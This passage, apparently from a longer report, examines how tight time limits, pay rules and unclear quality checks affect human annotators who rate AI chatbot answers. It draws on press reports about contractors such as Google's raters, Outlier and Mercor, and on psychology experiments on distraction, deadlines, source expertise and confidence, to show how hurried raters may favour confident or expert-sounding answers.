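Alba's (2023) Bloomberg report, *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, describes the people who rated answers from Bard, the Google chatbot later renamed Gemini. Internal documents showed deadlines as short as three minutes for checking an answer. Some workers earned as little as $14 an hour. They had to judge answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without any particular expertise. One worker had to compare two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care and rate them for helpfulness and relevance.

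In its guidelines, Google told raters to look for misleading content using "your current knowledge or quick web search" and did not require a rigorous fact check for rating helpfulness. One example treated an answer's wrong year for Michael Jackson's film *Moonwalker* as a minor error. Ed Stackhouse, who worked for the contractor Appen, wrote to Congress that the required speed could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous".

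Google denied that an automated system flagged workers for being slow. It said that its suppliers set working conditions and that ratings didn't directly affect its models' output. It also said that some of the workers who worried about accuracy might have been rating tone or presentation instead. Accenture, another contractor, declined to discuss client work, and Appen didn't respond.

A worker who was asked to judge tone and presentation wasn't being careless by doing so. But Google said only that some workers were asked to do this, and the published guidelines did ask raters to assess misleading information. An annotator who gives a single helpfulness rating has to combine judgements of presentation and accuracy, and a reward model trained on that rating can't separate them.

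By 2025, reports described similar pressure at other contractors. The Nation (2025) quoted an estimate that Google might depend on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors. One of them, GlobalLogic, declined to comment. A worker on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checked facts all day, had five minutes for each task, and was closely timed. A former Outlier worker had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions. Outlier's general manager has described the work as a flexible way to earn extra income, and says the company has paid contributors hundreds of millions of dollars in a year.

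The 2026 reports suggest that tight time limits had reached highly educated workers. Victoria, the communications specialist whose client cut the time for each task, told Bianet that the project's workforce tripled at about the same time. Tasks disappeared from the queue within seconds, and her paid work fell from twenty hours a week to three hours over her last two weeks. Competition for tasks gave her and her colleagues another reason, besides the timer, to finish quickly.

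In Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), Yale researcher Julián Posada cites journalist Josh Dzieza's interviews with more than 30 workers on AI-training platforms. Nearly all of them described rising demands, shrinking time per task and falling pay. One designer labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until the project ended. Days later the same work returned under another name at $16 an hour.

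Some of the disputes have gone to court. Scale AI and its co-defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle workers' claims over unpaid wages and expenses, while denying that they broke the law. As of 17 November 2026, the judge had not ruled on final approval of the settlement.

Workers who contact journalists or unions are unlikely to be typical. But different reporters heard about similar timers and pay rules from workers at different companies, and the three-minute deadlines appear in documents, so some annotators probably work under limits this tight.

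### The better-paid end

Advertised pay for annotation work varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports up to $250 an hour for dermatologists and $150 for poets at Mercor, a firm that supplies experts to AI companies. Infobae reports that Outlier advertises up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. These figures are mostly advertised maximums, so they show the range of offers better than typical earnings.

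The rules for better-paid work can also encourage slower reading. Mercor's contractors may stay on one project for weeks or months. The company tracks their time to confirm that they are working during the hours they bill, and if it pays for those hours, they lose no pay by reading an answer twice. Reviewers on OpenAI's Project Lily have to give written reasons for their scores, which should make it harder to choose at a glance. People who audit the work of OpenAI's contractors treat unusually quick turnaround as one sign that a contractor has used a chatbot, IBTimes Australia reports.

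High pay doesn't guarantee enough time, though. Mercor calls its contractors independent, but in a Texas lawsuit described by Infobae, workers allege that it controlled their hours and deducted some before paying them. Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for US doctors, but tasks on some of its projects expire without pay. These accounts don't show how much preference data comes from hurried workers and how much from specialists with time to think.

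### What fits into five minutes

Suppose an annotator has five minutes to compare two 500-word answers and reads at 238 words a minute, an ordinary pace for silent reading in English. Reading both answers once takes 1,000 ÷ 238, or about 4.2 minutes. That leaves about 48 seconds to reread anything, look something up and decide, or less if she also has to write feedback.

If checking each point takes 30 seconds, as the lease example assumes, she has time to check one. The annotator in that example who was 75% sure of B and wanted to be 90% sure would end up 79% sure.

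With Bard's three-minute deadline, she would get through only 714 words: all of the first answer and 214 words of the second. She would have to judge the rest of the second answer, more than half of it, by how it looked or by assuming it was like the beginning.

Because reading takes up most of the time, small changes to the limit have large effects on checking. Cutting the limit by a sixth, from six minutes to five, cuts the time for checking by more than half, from 108 seconds to 48. Raising the limit from five minutes to fifteen leaves 648 seconds for checking, more than thirteen times as much. Under a fixed limit, longer answers leave less time for checking, even though they usually contain more claims to check. If each answer were 95 words longer, reading would take up the whole five minutes.

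At 200 words a minute, she would need all five minutes to read both answers, while at 300 she would have 1 minute 40 seconds left. Many comparisons are much shorter. If the two lease answers came to 250 words in total, she could read both in just over a minute at the slower speed and have nearly four minutes for checking. Some contractors allow an hour or more for a task.

Annotators don't have to read every word. One who sees a serious error in the first paragraph of an answer can reasonably stop reading it. The calculation shows only how little checking a five-minute limit allows someone who reads two long answers in full, not how annotators use the time.

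### Working conditions in the theories' terms

The conditions that workers describe affect their ability, their motivation and their sufficiency threshold, the confidence they want before they stop.

| Working condition | What it changes | Expected effect on an annotator |
|---|---|---|
| A short AET and a timer | Ability | She reads and checks less of the content |
| Little or no pay after the limit | Ability | She can take more time only at her own expense |
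| Unfamiliar subjects and little training | Ability | She can't spot errors without looking things up |
| Instructions that excuse her from careful fact-checking | Sufficiency threshold | She stops sooner, as the client intends |
| Not knowing who uses her ratings, or how | Motivation | She feels less responsible for the result |
| Quality checks and possible suspension | Motivation and sufficiency threshold | She wants to be surer before choosing |

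The evidence is strongest for reduced ability to evaluate answers. Besides the time limits, 46% of respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey said that at least once a week they were given tasks they felt poorly trained for, and another 37% said this happened at least once a month. Google used to encourage Gemini raters to skip specialised answers they weren't qualified to judge. According to the study, it changed this policy in late 2024 and encouraged them to rate the parts they understood.

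An annotator who follows that advice but knows no tenancy law can rate the lease answers only on how clear, polite and well organised they are, so her rating will depend heavily on surface cues however much time she has.

Low motivation is harder to show. The raters who spoke to Alba didn't know where the answers came from or where their feedback went. Outlier gives its clients code names and, as one worker told AlgorithmWatch, forbids workers to discuss who they might be. Such secrecy may make it hard for annotators to believe that any one rating matters. Yet Stackhouse cared enough about Bard's accuracy to write to Congress, and 74% of the union's respondents worried that AI would help spread disinformation. People who care this much are probably more willing than others to speak to reporters or fill in a survey, so we can't tell from this evidence how many annotators are indifferent.

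Pay is also hard to place in the theories, because a higher wage doesn't necessarily increase any of the sources of motivation that Petty and Cacioppo list, though it might make an annotator more anxious to keep the work. How the company calculates pay may matter more than the amount. A lawyer on $400 an hour who loses all pay for a task when it expires has a stronger reason to guess at the last minute than someone earning $15 an hour with no time limit.

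### Wanting to be right without enough time

Quality checks and time limits push annotators in opposite directions. Bianet reports that professionals with mortgages and debts worried in the chat channel of Victoria's project that one poorly rated task could end their work. That threat should make an annotator want to be more confident before she chooses, but the timer keeps her from reaching that confidence. When time runs out, she has to choose based on whatever she has noticed.

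The annotator could work past the limit without pay, or skip the task if the project allows it. Some workers use a chatbot to finish. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, said managers told raters to ask Gemini about anything they didn't know instead of spending an hour on their own research. This gives her more information, but from the kind of system she is supposed to be checking. If Gemini confidently repeats answer B's mistake about the law, she may become surer of the wrong choice.

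The effect of a quality check also depends on what the contractor compares an annotator's rating with. If a lawyer has already established that answer B misstates the law, an annotator who marks B as better fails the check, and if the contractor explains why, she learns to distrust cues such as B's firm tone and numbered points. If the contractor instead compares her choice with those of other hurried annotators, and most of them prefer B because it looks thorough, she is safest choosing B too, even if she has found the error. This second kind of check could teach her to rely on the same cues as the other annotators.

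Workers may not know which kind of check they face. In the union's survey, 86% said the standards for staying in good standing were somewhat or very unclear. One person who had worked on several platforms said companies often rejected work without explanation, which made it impossible to improve.

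## What time limits and distraction do in persuasion and judgement experiments

The conditions that annotators describe would do little harm if people could judge a text as well in a hurry as they can with plenty of time. Psychologists first tested this by distracting people, and later by setting time limits.

In a 1976 experiment by Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock, students listened to a persuasive message with either strong or weak arguments while noting where an X flashed on a screen. The more often it flashed, the less attention they had left for thinking about the message. As the flashes became more frequent, students agreed more with the weak arguments and less with the strong ones.

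Distraction makes a message more persuasive only if close attention would have produced objections, not in every case as an older view held. Someone who listens closely to a weak argument mostly thinks of what is wrong with it, while someone who listens closely to a strong one mostly thinks of further reasons to accept it. Distraction interrupts both kinds of thought, so it can make a strong argument less persuasive.

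This result is more worrying for annotation than a general rise in persuasion would be, because an annotator's choice between two answers depends on the difference in how convincing they are. Anything that makes both more convincing by the same amount doesn't affect her choice. For example, a good answer that scores 2 points above a poor one on the reward model's scale wins 88% of the time. If hurry raised both scores by 1 point, that rate would stay the same. If hurry lowered the good answer's score by 0.75 and raised the poor one's by 0.75, the gap would shrink to 0.5 and the good answer would win only 62% of the time.

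The 1976 experiment provides less evidence about cues. Reimer and colleagues cite it to support the claim that time pressure and distraction make people rely more on a source's expertise, but Petty, Wells and Brock varied the arguments, not the source. They found that distracted listeners gave less weight to the quality of the arguments, but the experiment doesn't show what the listeners relied on instead.

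In later experiments, distracted people were more likely to base their attitudes on the feelings they had while taking in the message. When experimenters gave them more time to think, argument quality regained its influence and their feelings mattered less. An annotator who keeps glancing at a timer or a queue of disappearing tasks is distracted as well as hurried, so a longer time limit might partly make up for the distraction.

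### Worse judgement and easier approval

Time pressure could make annotators worse at telling good answers from bad ones, or more willing to approve of whatever they read. Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *The Psychology of Fake News*, draw this distinction for news, defining truth discernment as belief in true news minus belief in false news, and overall belief as the average or sum of the two. A factor can raise overall belief without changing discernment.

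Signal detection theory, a statistical method that psychologists use for yes-or-no judgements, makes the distinction precise. It assumes that a judge forms an impression of each item's quality, with some random error, and says yes if the impression is above a cutoff. Her discrimination is how far apart her impressions of good and bad items are. Her response bias is where she sets the cutoff.

The table applies this to an invented batch of 1,000 AI answers, half accurate and half inaccurate. In the middle column, hurry makes annotators worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. In the last column, they tell them apart as well as before but lower their cutoff.

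| | Careful annotators | Weaker discrimination | Shift towards approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers approved | 400 of 500 | 350 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Inaccurate answers approved | 100 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 172 of 500 |
| Share of approved answers that are inaccurate | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Chance of preferring the accurate answer in a mixed pair | 88% | 77% | 88% |

When annotators approve or reject answers one at a time, weaker discrimination and a lower cutoff both lead them to approve more wrong answers. When they compare two answers, only weaker discrimination does harm, because they pick whichever answer impresses them more and don't use a cutoff. A reward model fitted to careful comparisons would score accurate answers about 2 points higher than inaccurate ones, and about 1.2 points higher if it were fitted to comparisons made with weaker discrimination.

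A shift towards approval can still affect comparisons that developers build from separate scores. When one reviewer scores four answers to the same prompt, as on OpenAI's Project Lily, her generosity raises all four scores and mostly cancels out. It doesn't cancel out if a developer compares a 6 from a rushed reviewer with a 5 from a careful one.

### Judging headlines against the clock

Experiments on news headlines resemble checking an AI system's claims, because the researchers know whether each headline is true. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, showed 760 American adults 32 headlines each, half of them true, laid out like Facebook posts. About half the participants could take as long as they liked to judge whether each headline was accurate, and the rest had 6 seconds. Everyone earned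 5 pence for each correct answer, but those with a limit lost the payment for any headline if they ran out of time, much as some annotators lose their pay when a task expires.

The limit wasn't severe. It was about an eighth shorter than the median response time in a pilot study without a limit, which was 6.9 seconds. Accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.6%. The standard measure of discrimination, on which 0 means guessing, fell from 1.44 to 1.17, and the statistical uncertainty around that drop was small. Both groups were somewhat biased towards calling headlines false, and the small difference in bias between them could easily have been due to chance.

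Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, these figures imply roughly that people shown one true and one false headline would pick the true one about 85% of the time without a time limit and 80% with one. A reward model fitted to such choices would score the true headline about 1.7 points above the false one without a limit and 1.4 points above it with one. In the earlier example, length alone gave an answer a lead of about 0.4 points. If time pressure did not change that lead, it would rise from 24% to 29% of the lead an answer gets for being true.

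Something like this seems to have happened with the cues in the experiment. Under time pressure, participants were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but their answers still depended partly on whether they had seen a headline before and whether it suited their politics. That fits the ELM's claim that cues become *relatively* more important.

An earlier study, *Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020), produced a different pattern. Participants judged each headline twice. For the first answer, they had 7 seconds, the average time people in a pre-test needed to read a headline, and had to remember a pattern of five dots in a grid while they judged it. They then saw the headline again, with no deadline and nothing to memorise, and could change their answer. A comparison group judged each headline once, without either constraint. The main experiment, with 1,012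 people, used political headlines, and a preliminary one, with 623 people, used politically neutral ones.

Participants believed false headlines more when they answered in a hurry than when they answered later, but they didn't believe true headlines more. For example, if belief in false headlines rose from 20% to 30% while belief in true ones stayed at 70%, truth discernment (the gap between the two) would fall from 50 points to 40, and average belief would rise from 45% to 50%. Hurry and memory load together therefore seem to have made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones and more inclined to accept headlines overall.

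The shift depended on the headline, however. Bago and colleagues compared hurried first answers with those of the group that had never hurried, and found that pressure raised belief in false headlines whatever their politics, but lowered belief in true headlines that clashed with the reader's own side. A hurried annotator may similarly be too generous to a plausible false claim and too harsh on an unwelcome true one.

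The two studies agree that hurried people are worse at telling true from false, but disagree about whether hurry also makes them more approving. Bago and colleagues combined a deadline with a memory task, so they can't say how much of their effect came from the deadline. Remembering dots while reading is more like watching for flashing Xs than working to a deadline. Sultan and colleagues used only a deadline and found no shift towards approval. The memory task may explain the disagreement, but so may other differences between the studies, including the headlines and the payment for correct answers. The disagreement matters little for comparisons, because weaker discrimination is what harms them.

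Participants in the main experiment rated headlines that suited their politics as more accurate, by about the same margin in their hurried and unhurried answers. Some researchers had expected the preference to grow with more time, on the theory that people use extra thought to defend their own side. If the result carries over to rating AI answers, longer deadlines should help annotators catch false claims but not make them fairer to answers they disagree with.

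People can read a headline in a few seconds, though, and they judge it mostly from what they already know. In the headline experiments, extra time allowed only extra thought. An annotator rating a 500-word answer needs time to read it and perhaps to look something up. Extra time could help annotators more if they use it to search for the law on leases.

### Readers who don't understand

Annotators who run out of time before they understand an answer still have to choose. Ratneshwar and Chaiken (1991), in *Comprehension's Role in Persuasion*, created this situation by varying how long people could look at the description of a new product. They told some participants that an expert had invented it and others that a novice had. The inventor's expertise influenced people who had understood little of the description but made no difference to those who had understood more.

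Expertise went from having no effect to a clear one, which is evidence that a cue's influence can rise in absolute terms as time gets shorter. This is a stronger finding than a drop in discrimination alone.

In a second study, the researchers varied prior knowledge instead of time, and people again relied on the expert when they understood little. A longer deadline alone would therefore do little to help an annotator who has never studied tenancy law.

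Their pilot study may be more relevant to annotation, where the source is usually unnamed. In it, people blamed the source for descriptions they couldn't follow, and thought less of those descriptions. A hurried annotator could likewise blame a dense but correct answer for being hard to follow, and prefer a clear one she hasn't checked.

This runs counter to the common worry that technical language impresses readers who don't understand it. If readers think less of an author whose writing is difficult, the easier answer has the advantage when time is short. Both effects could also occur. For instance, a few technical terms might make an answer sound expert, while a page of them might make it unreadable. No experiment here varied the amount of difficult language under a deadline, so the net effect is unknown.

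### Choosing between two options

Most persuasion experiments show each participant one message, whereas annotators usually compare at least two answers. Research on shopping is closer to the annotators' task. Nowlis, in *The effect of time pressure on the choice between brands*, found that people who had to choose quickly were more likely to pick a higher-quality brand over a lower-quality one, and the model with the most features over a basic model.

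Time pressure moved choices in a consistent direction, and a higher cue weight would appear in ratings the same way. If hurry had only made people careless, their choices should have moved closer to an even split, whichever option they had preferred before. People can see a brand's reputation and a long list of features at a glance, but working out whether the extras are worth the price takes longer.

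The comparison with AI answers has limits. Extra features on a camera are real, so a shopper who wants them isn't making a mistake, but six numbered points in an answer about leases are only claims, and one of them may be false. There is also no correct choice of camera, so Nowlis's result shows what hurried people favour but not whether they chose worse.

The shoppers may have chosen sensibly. Psychologists describe some shortcuts as "fast and frugal" because they use only the most informative cues and can still give accurate results. Sultan and colleagues mention that such shortcuts might help people stay accurate under a deadline, but they doubted that readers had a good one for spotting false news, and accuracy did fall. Whether annotators have a good one depends on how well the visible features of AI answers track quality, which will vary by subject. Working code may be easier to recognise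 from its layout than a correct statement of law.

### First impressions

The order in which people learn things also affects what they conclude. In a primacy effect, early information counts for more than later information. Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, proposed that primacy effects come from "freezing", in which people settle on a judgement and then become less aware of alternatives and of evidence against it. They expected freezing to also cause people to judge others by ethnic stereotypes, and to cause anchoring, in which a number that someone has just seen pulls their own estimate towards it.

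Their three experiments, with 200 high school students and 144 women training as teachers, tested whether time pressure strengthens all three habits and whether the habits weaken when people worry that someone will evaluate their judgement and find it wrong. *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* reports three further experiments, which strongly confirmed the predictions about first impressions and supported the 1983 findings on time pressure and fear of evaluation.

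Anchoring could affect numerical scores, since an annotator who has just given one answer 6 out of 7 may start from 6 when she scores the next. Primacy could affect what annotators notice in an answer. If answer B in the lease example opens with a firm and correct statement and misstates the law only in its fifth point, a hurried annotator may have settled on B before she reaches the error. The same error in the first sentence would count much more against B.

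The order of the answers could also affect ratings, because the annotator has to read one of them first. Developers can limit the harm by putting each model's answer on the left in half of the comparisons, so that any advantage for the first answer adds noise without favouring either model. Shuffling can't protect against the order effect within a single answer, because everyone reads the opening before the end.

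The experimenters studied impressions of people, not of texts, so the size of the effect for AI answers is uncertain. An annotator can also scroll back up, which someone hearing a list of personality traits can't do.

Kruglanski and Freund also predicted that a deadline would affect people who feared evaluation more than people who didn't. The HSM implies much the same difference between conscientious and uninterested annotators. On this reasoning, contractors who check quality closely have the most to gain from longer time limits, because their annotators would use the time.

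Tiredness seems to have much the same effect as time pressure. In *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, students who had just taken a long university exam relied on first impressions more than students who hadn't. The difference disappeared when the researchers made students accountable for their impressions. One explanation the researchers discuss is that thinking takes more effort when people are tired, so they want more strongly to reach a definite conclusion and stop.

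Requiring written reasons, as Project Lily does, might offset tiredness late in a shift for annotators who check facts all day, if they feel answerable for those reasons. But the tired students still had time to think harder when they knew they would have to answer for their views, and an annotator with 48 seconds left after reading has less time to do so.

### When a little pressure does no harm

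Ratings don't necessarily get steadily worse as time gets shorter, because a moderate limit may make people concentrate. Suri and Monroe (2003), in *The Effects of Time Constraints on Consumers' Judgments of Prices and Products*, treat a time limit as affecting both shoppers' motivation to think about the information and the mental resources they have for it. If a deadline raises motivation but uses up resources, a moderate one could make people read more carefully than they would with no deadline, while a severe one could leave them unable to read properly however hard they tried.

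Suri and Monroe studied price, which shoppers can see both as a sign of quality and as money they must give up. Similarly, a long answer may look thorough to an annotator on a timer, but it also takes reading time that she may not have. Length could therefore help an answer under one deadline and hurt it under another.

In *Message sidedness in advertising*, Kao showed 336 undergraduates an advertisement under low, moderate or high time pressure. Some saw a one-sided message and others a two-sided one, which includes drawbacks or opposing points as well as arguments in favour. Students under moderate pressure liked the advertisement more than those under low or high pressure. They also had a better opinion of the brand and were more inclined to buy than those under high pressure, but did not differ on these measures from those under low pressure.

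Which message worked better depended on time pressure and on the students' need for cognition, or how much they enjoyed thinking.

| Students' need for cognition | Low time pressure | Moderate time pressure | High time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Two-sided more persuasive | Two-sided more persuasive | No difference |
| Low | One-sided more persuasive | Two-sided more persuasive | One-sided more persuasive |

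Students who enjoyed thinking gave the advertisement credit for admitting drawbacks unless they were short of time. Those who didn't enjoy it responded to the admissions only under moderate time pressure. They may not have bothered to read closely without a real deadline, and may not have managed to under a severe one.

In the lease example, answer A says the outcome depends on the country and the contract. If annotators behave like Kao's students, a moderate deadline could favour A, while a severe one could remove its advantage, or reverse it for annotators who don't enjoy this kind of thinking. A developer who wants models to admit exceptions would then get ratings that favour such answers less strongly under a severe deadline.

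The evidence for this is thin, though. Six combinations of message and deadline divided the 336 students into groups of 56, or about 28 after splitting by need for cognition. That is few for such an intricate pattern, and a chance result in one or two groups would change the conclusion. Kao also measured how favourable students' attitudes were, which doesn't show how accurate they were. The higher liking under moderate pressure could be a general shift towards approval, without more careful reading. Such a shift is less able to explain the change in which message worked better, because it should have helped both messages alike.

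Accuracy is easier to measure in tasks with right answers, such as face matching, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person. In *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, observers worked to a target of 4, 2 or 1 seconds per pair. Observers could complete the task within the 2-second and 4-second limits, but 6 of the 20 failed to keep to the 1-second target over the whole experiment. Accuracy was worst at 1 second, and the extra errors there made up about 10% of all errors.

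This result suggests that a deadline can be shorter than people would like and do little harm as long as it leaves enough time for the task, but that accuracy drops once it doesn't. The annotator in the earlier example needs 4.2 minutes to read two 500-word answers. Cutting her time from fifteen minutes to ten might do little harm, but cutting it from five to four would stop her before she reached the last lines.

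The researchers also set time targets much as contractors use AETs. Observers could go over the target on a hard pair and make up the time on an easy one. In the 1-second condition they went over on about one pair in four, and their accuracy on those pairs was no worse. An average target therefore lets annotators spend more time where they need it, provided that the contractor really judges them on the average, whereas a separate deadline for each task does not.

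In experiments on judging faces, people see both photographs at once and have no claims to look up. The minimum time needed to rate a pair of AI answers probably depends on the pair's length and difficulty, so a single time target for a whole project could be generous for most tasks and far too short for the hardest.

### Using an AI system's advice in a hurry

Some annotators ask a chatbot for help when they run short of time, as GlobalLogic's managers reportedly told raters to do. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compares ways of giving people such help. In an "AI-before" arrangement, people see the system's suggestion before they decide. In "AI-after", they decide first, then see the suggestion and may change their minds. A third arrangement mixes the two.

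Under time pressure, people in the AI-before arrangement were significantly faster than those in the other two. That speed makes the arrangement attractive to anyone with a target to meet. An annotator comparing two answers about a lease, for example, can finish sooner by asking Gemini which is correct before reading either.

Reading first doesn't remove the risk of overreliance, which means following the system when it is wrong. In the AI-after arrangement, overreliance rose marginally under time pressure. The researchers suspect that this depends on how much pressure people were under at each stage. An annotator who spends four of her five minutes reading and then asks a chatbot about a point that worries her has little time left to question its reply.

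A marginal increase is weak evidence. The experiment's participants were also making their own decisions with a system's help, whereas most annotators are judging the system's output and so have more reason to be suspicious of it. The finding applies most directly to annotators who use a second AI system to check the first, and to projects whose software shows annotators a machine's rating alongside the answers.

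The same researchers found that time pressure can have lasting effects. Participants who had worked under it performed much the same after it was lifted later in the study. Bago and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect. People who gave a hurried answer about neutral headlines, then reconsidered without a time limit, were still slightly worse at telling true from false than people who had never given a hurried answer. With political headlines, first answers had this lasting effect only when the headline clashed with the reader's own side.

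Relaxing the deadline for annotators who are used to a tight one may therefore improve ratings less than a contractor expects. Sending a rushed comparison back to the annotator who made it may also improve ratings less than giving it to someone who hasn't seen it.

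## Confident, expert-sounding and agreeable answers

The 1976 distraction experiment did not show what people rely on when they can't concentrate on the arguments. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) tested one possibility, the expertise of the source. They gave everyone the same amount of time and varied how much reason the listeners had to care.

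### An expert's name against a good argument

In the experiment, 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri listened over headphones to a recorded proposal that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The researchers said that the university's new chancellor was collecting ideas for changes in policy, and that the psychology department wanted students to rate the recordings for broadcast on campus radio. They varied three things:

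- Half the students believed the changes would come the following year and affect them. The rest believed the changes would come in ten years.
- Half believed that the proposal came from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor of education. The rest believed that it came from a class at a local high school.
- Half heard eight strong arguments that relied on statistics and other data, such as test scores that had recovered at universities with the exam. The rest heard eight weak ones that relied on opinions and examples, such as a friend of the author's who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

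The same man read every version, and the strong and weak versions were equally long. The table shows students' average attitudes to the exam as standard scores, where 0 is the average for everyone in the study and higher scores are more favourable. Students who had heard no message averaged −0.18.

| | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|
| Exam affects them, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
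| Exam affects them, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Exam doesn't affect them, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Exam doesn't affect them, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students who expected to take the exam, strong arguments raised attitudes by about 1.1 points on average, and an expert source raised them by about 0.1. Among students who did not expect to take it, strong arguments added only 0.3 and an expert source added 0.7. The ELM requires only that cues gain influence relative to arguments, but here the expert source's own effect was also about six times as large in the second group.

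Annotators often face a choice similar to one between a good argument from a non-expert and a poor argument from an expert. Students who expected to take the exam were far more favourable after the non-expert's good argument (0.61) than after the expert's poor one (−0.38). Students who didn't expect to take it were more favourable after the expert's poor argument (0.25) than after the non-expert's good one (−0.12). If annotators judged AI answers the same way, an indifferent annotator would prefer a badly argued answer that sounded expert to a plain, well-argued one.

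The evidence for that reversal is weak, though. Each of the eight groups had only about 18 students, and the gap between 0.25 and −0.12 could easily be due to chance. The finding that expertise mattered more to the indifferent students was only just statistically significant. However, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found the same pattern with magazine advertisements. The endorsers were either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens, and the celebrities had more influence on people who had little reason to care about the product.

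Time pressure played no part in the 1981 result, because the recording ran at the same speed for everyone and nobody could skim it or run out of time. The indifferent students recalled as many of the arguments as the others did, so they had taken the arguments in but given them little weight. A contractor who tested annotators on an answer's contents would not detect this kind of indifference.

Petty and colleagues also asked all the students how good the arguments were. On a scale from 1 to 11, the strong arguments averaged 8.9 and the weak ones 4.5, a gap of 4.4 points. If the indifferent half had seen no difference, the other half would have had to rate them nearly 9 points apart, almost the whole scale, to produce that gap. So the indifferent students probably noticed that the weak arguments were weak, though this hardly affected their opinion of the exam.

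Clients ask annotators which answer is better, not whether they agree with it, so the results for attitudes may overstate how much an indifferent annotator would neglect content.

### Expertise without a name

Annotators usually don't know which model wrote an answer, so they can infer expertise only from the text. The 1981 results suggest that a text can make its source seem much more expert. The researchers asked students to rate how qualified the speaker was, regardless of how they felt about his message. Naming the expert source raised this rating from 5.7 to 6.8 out of 11, while strong arguments raised it from 4.9 to 7.6.

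In a study by Reimer and colleagues, students seemed to judge an author's expertise partly from his arguments. The researchers suggest that the students in the 1981 study who cared about the exam may have done the same.

Several features of an AI answer could make it sound expert without making it more accurate. It might use technical terms, cite sources, give precise figures or contain few hedges (phrases such as "usually" or "I think" that limit a claim). Suppose answer B in the lease example gave the tenant's notice period as 62 days and cited a section of a housing act. An annotator who skims might conclude from the number and the citation that the writer knows the law.

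An annotator who reads closely but looks nothing up could be just as impressed, because the figure and the statute would improve the answer if they were correct and relevant. The most attentive students in the 1981 experiment also couldn't check the statistics they heard through their headphones, so they took them on trust. The experiment's "strong" arguments were ones that would be strong if their evidence were true.

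Language models can invent evidence, so careful reading without checking might make ratings worse. An annotator who skims may never reach an invented statistic, while one who weighs every sentence counts it in the answer's favour. This is an inference, since the researchers didn't compare true figures with false ones. If it is right, more motivation would help annotators resist a confident tone, but they would need time to look things up to catch invented details.

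### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

The confidence heuristic is the rule that a more confident speaker probably knows more. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that when he gave stocks a 70% chance of rising, about 70% of them rose. The other was overconfident.

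Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. A Wake Forest University press release (2001) that seems to describe the same research reported that two thirds would rather hire him. His confidence made students think he knew more. In the third experiment, it also made them think he had been right more often.

Trusting the more confident speaker is a sound rule when confidence tracks accuracy. The Conversation's *Confused about who to believe when information clashes* describes a game theory proof that everyone ends up believing the right answer if people state claims as confidently as they believe them and listeners are swayed in proportion to that confidence. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) tested this with pairs who conferred to identify a target, such as a face, when only one partner had good information about it.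 The results supported the rule, but both partners gained from a correct answer, so neither had a reason to bluff.

People who compete to be believed have a reason to bluff. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* reports experiments in which advisers sold their advice. The advisers were overconfident, which helped them sell, and they became more overconfident when they competed with other sellers. Paid comparison of AI answers is closer to this market than to Pulford's pairs, because an answer succeeds if annotators choose it over its rival.

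Buyers of advice can penalize false confidence only if they find out about it. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, had 377 people, mostly students, guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant had a fictional adviser who was either right about all five photographs or wrong about all five, and who claimed to be either about 95% or about 30% confident. Some participants learned after each photograph how accurate the advice had been, and some never did. Others could buy this information with a lottery ticket, and could win at most two tickets per photograph.

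When participants never learned how accurate the advice was, they judged advisers by their confidence, and it made no difference whether the adviser was right. They gave the confident adviser an average credibility rating of 3.54, against 3.20 for the hesitant one. They also moved their own guesses 93% of the way towards the confident adviser's, but only 60% of the way towards the hesitant one's.

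Participants who learned the truth each time rated a confident adviser lower than a hesitant one who was wrong just as often (2.39 against 2.98). Confidence therefore helps a wrong adviser until listeners discover his errors, and then it lowers their opinion of him.

Confidence also made people less likely to check. Participants who could buy the information did so for about 32% of photographs when their adviser was hesitant, but for only about 13% when the adviser was confident. They had no time limit, but they had to give up a lottery ticket to check, as an annotator has to give up time.

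If annotators behave the same way, those with time to check only one claim will tend to choose the one that sounds unsure. In the lease example, the annotator would look up answer A's correct statement that the outcome depends on the contract, and would not check answer B's firm but false statement.

Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people a test of how readily they question their first answer to a problem. Those who scored low took a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who scored high tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation suggested that certainty was justified. The difference appeared both when participants judged one forecaster and when they chose between forecasters, as annotators choose between answers.

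Forecasters also seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. By analogy, an answer that is firm about settled law and cautious about the rest might impress a reflective annotator more than one that is firm throughout.

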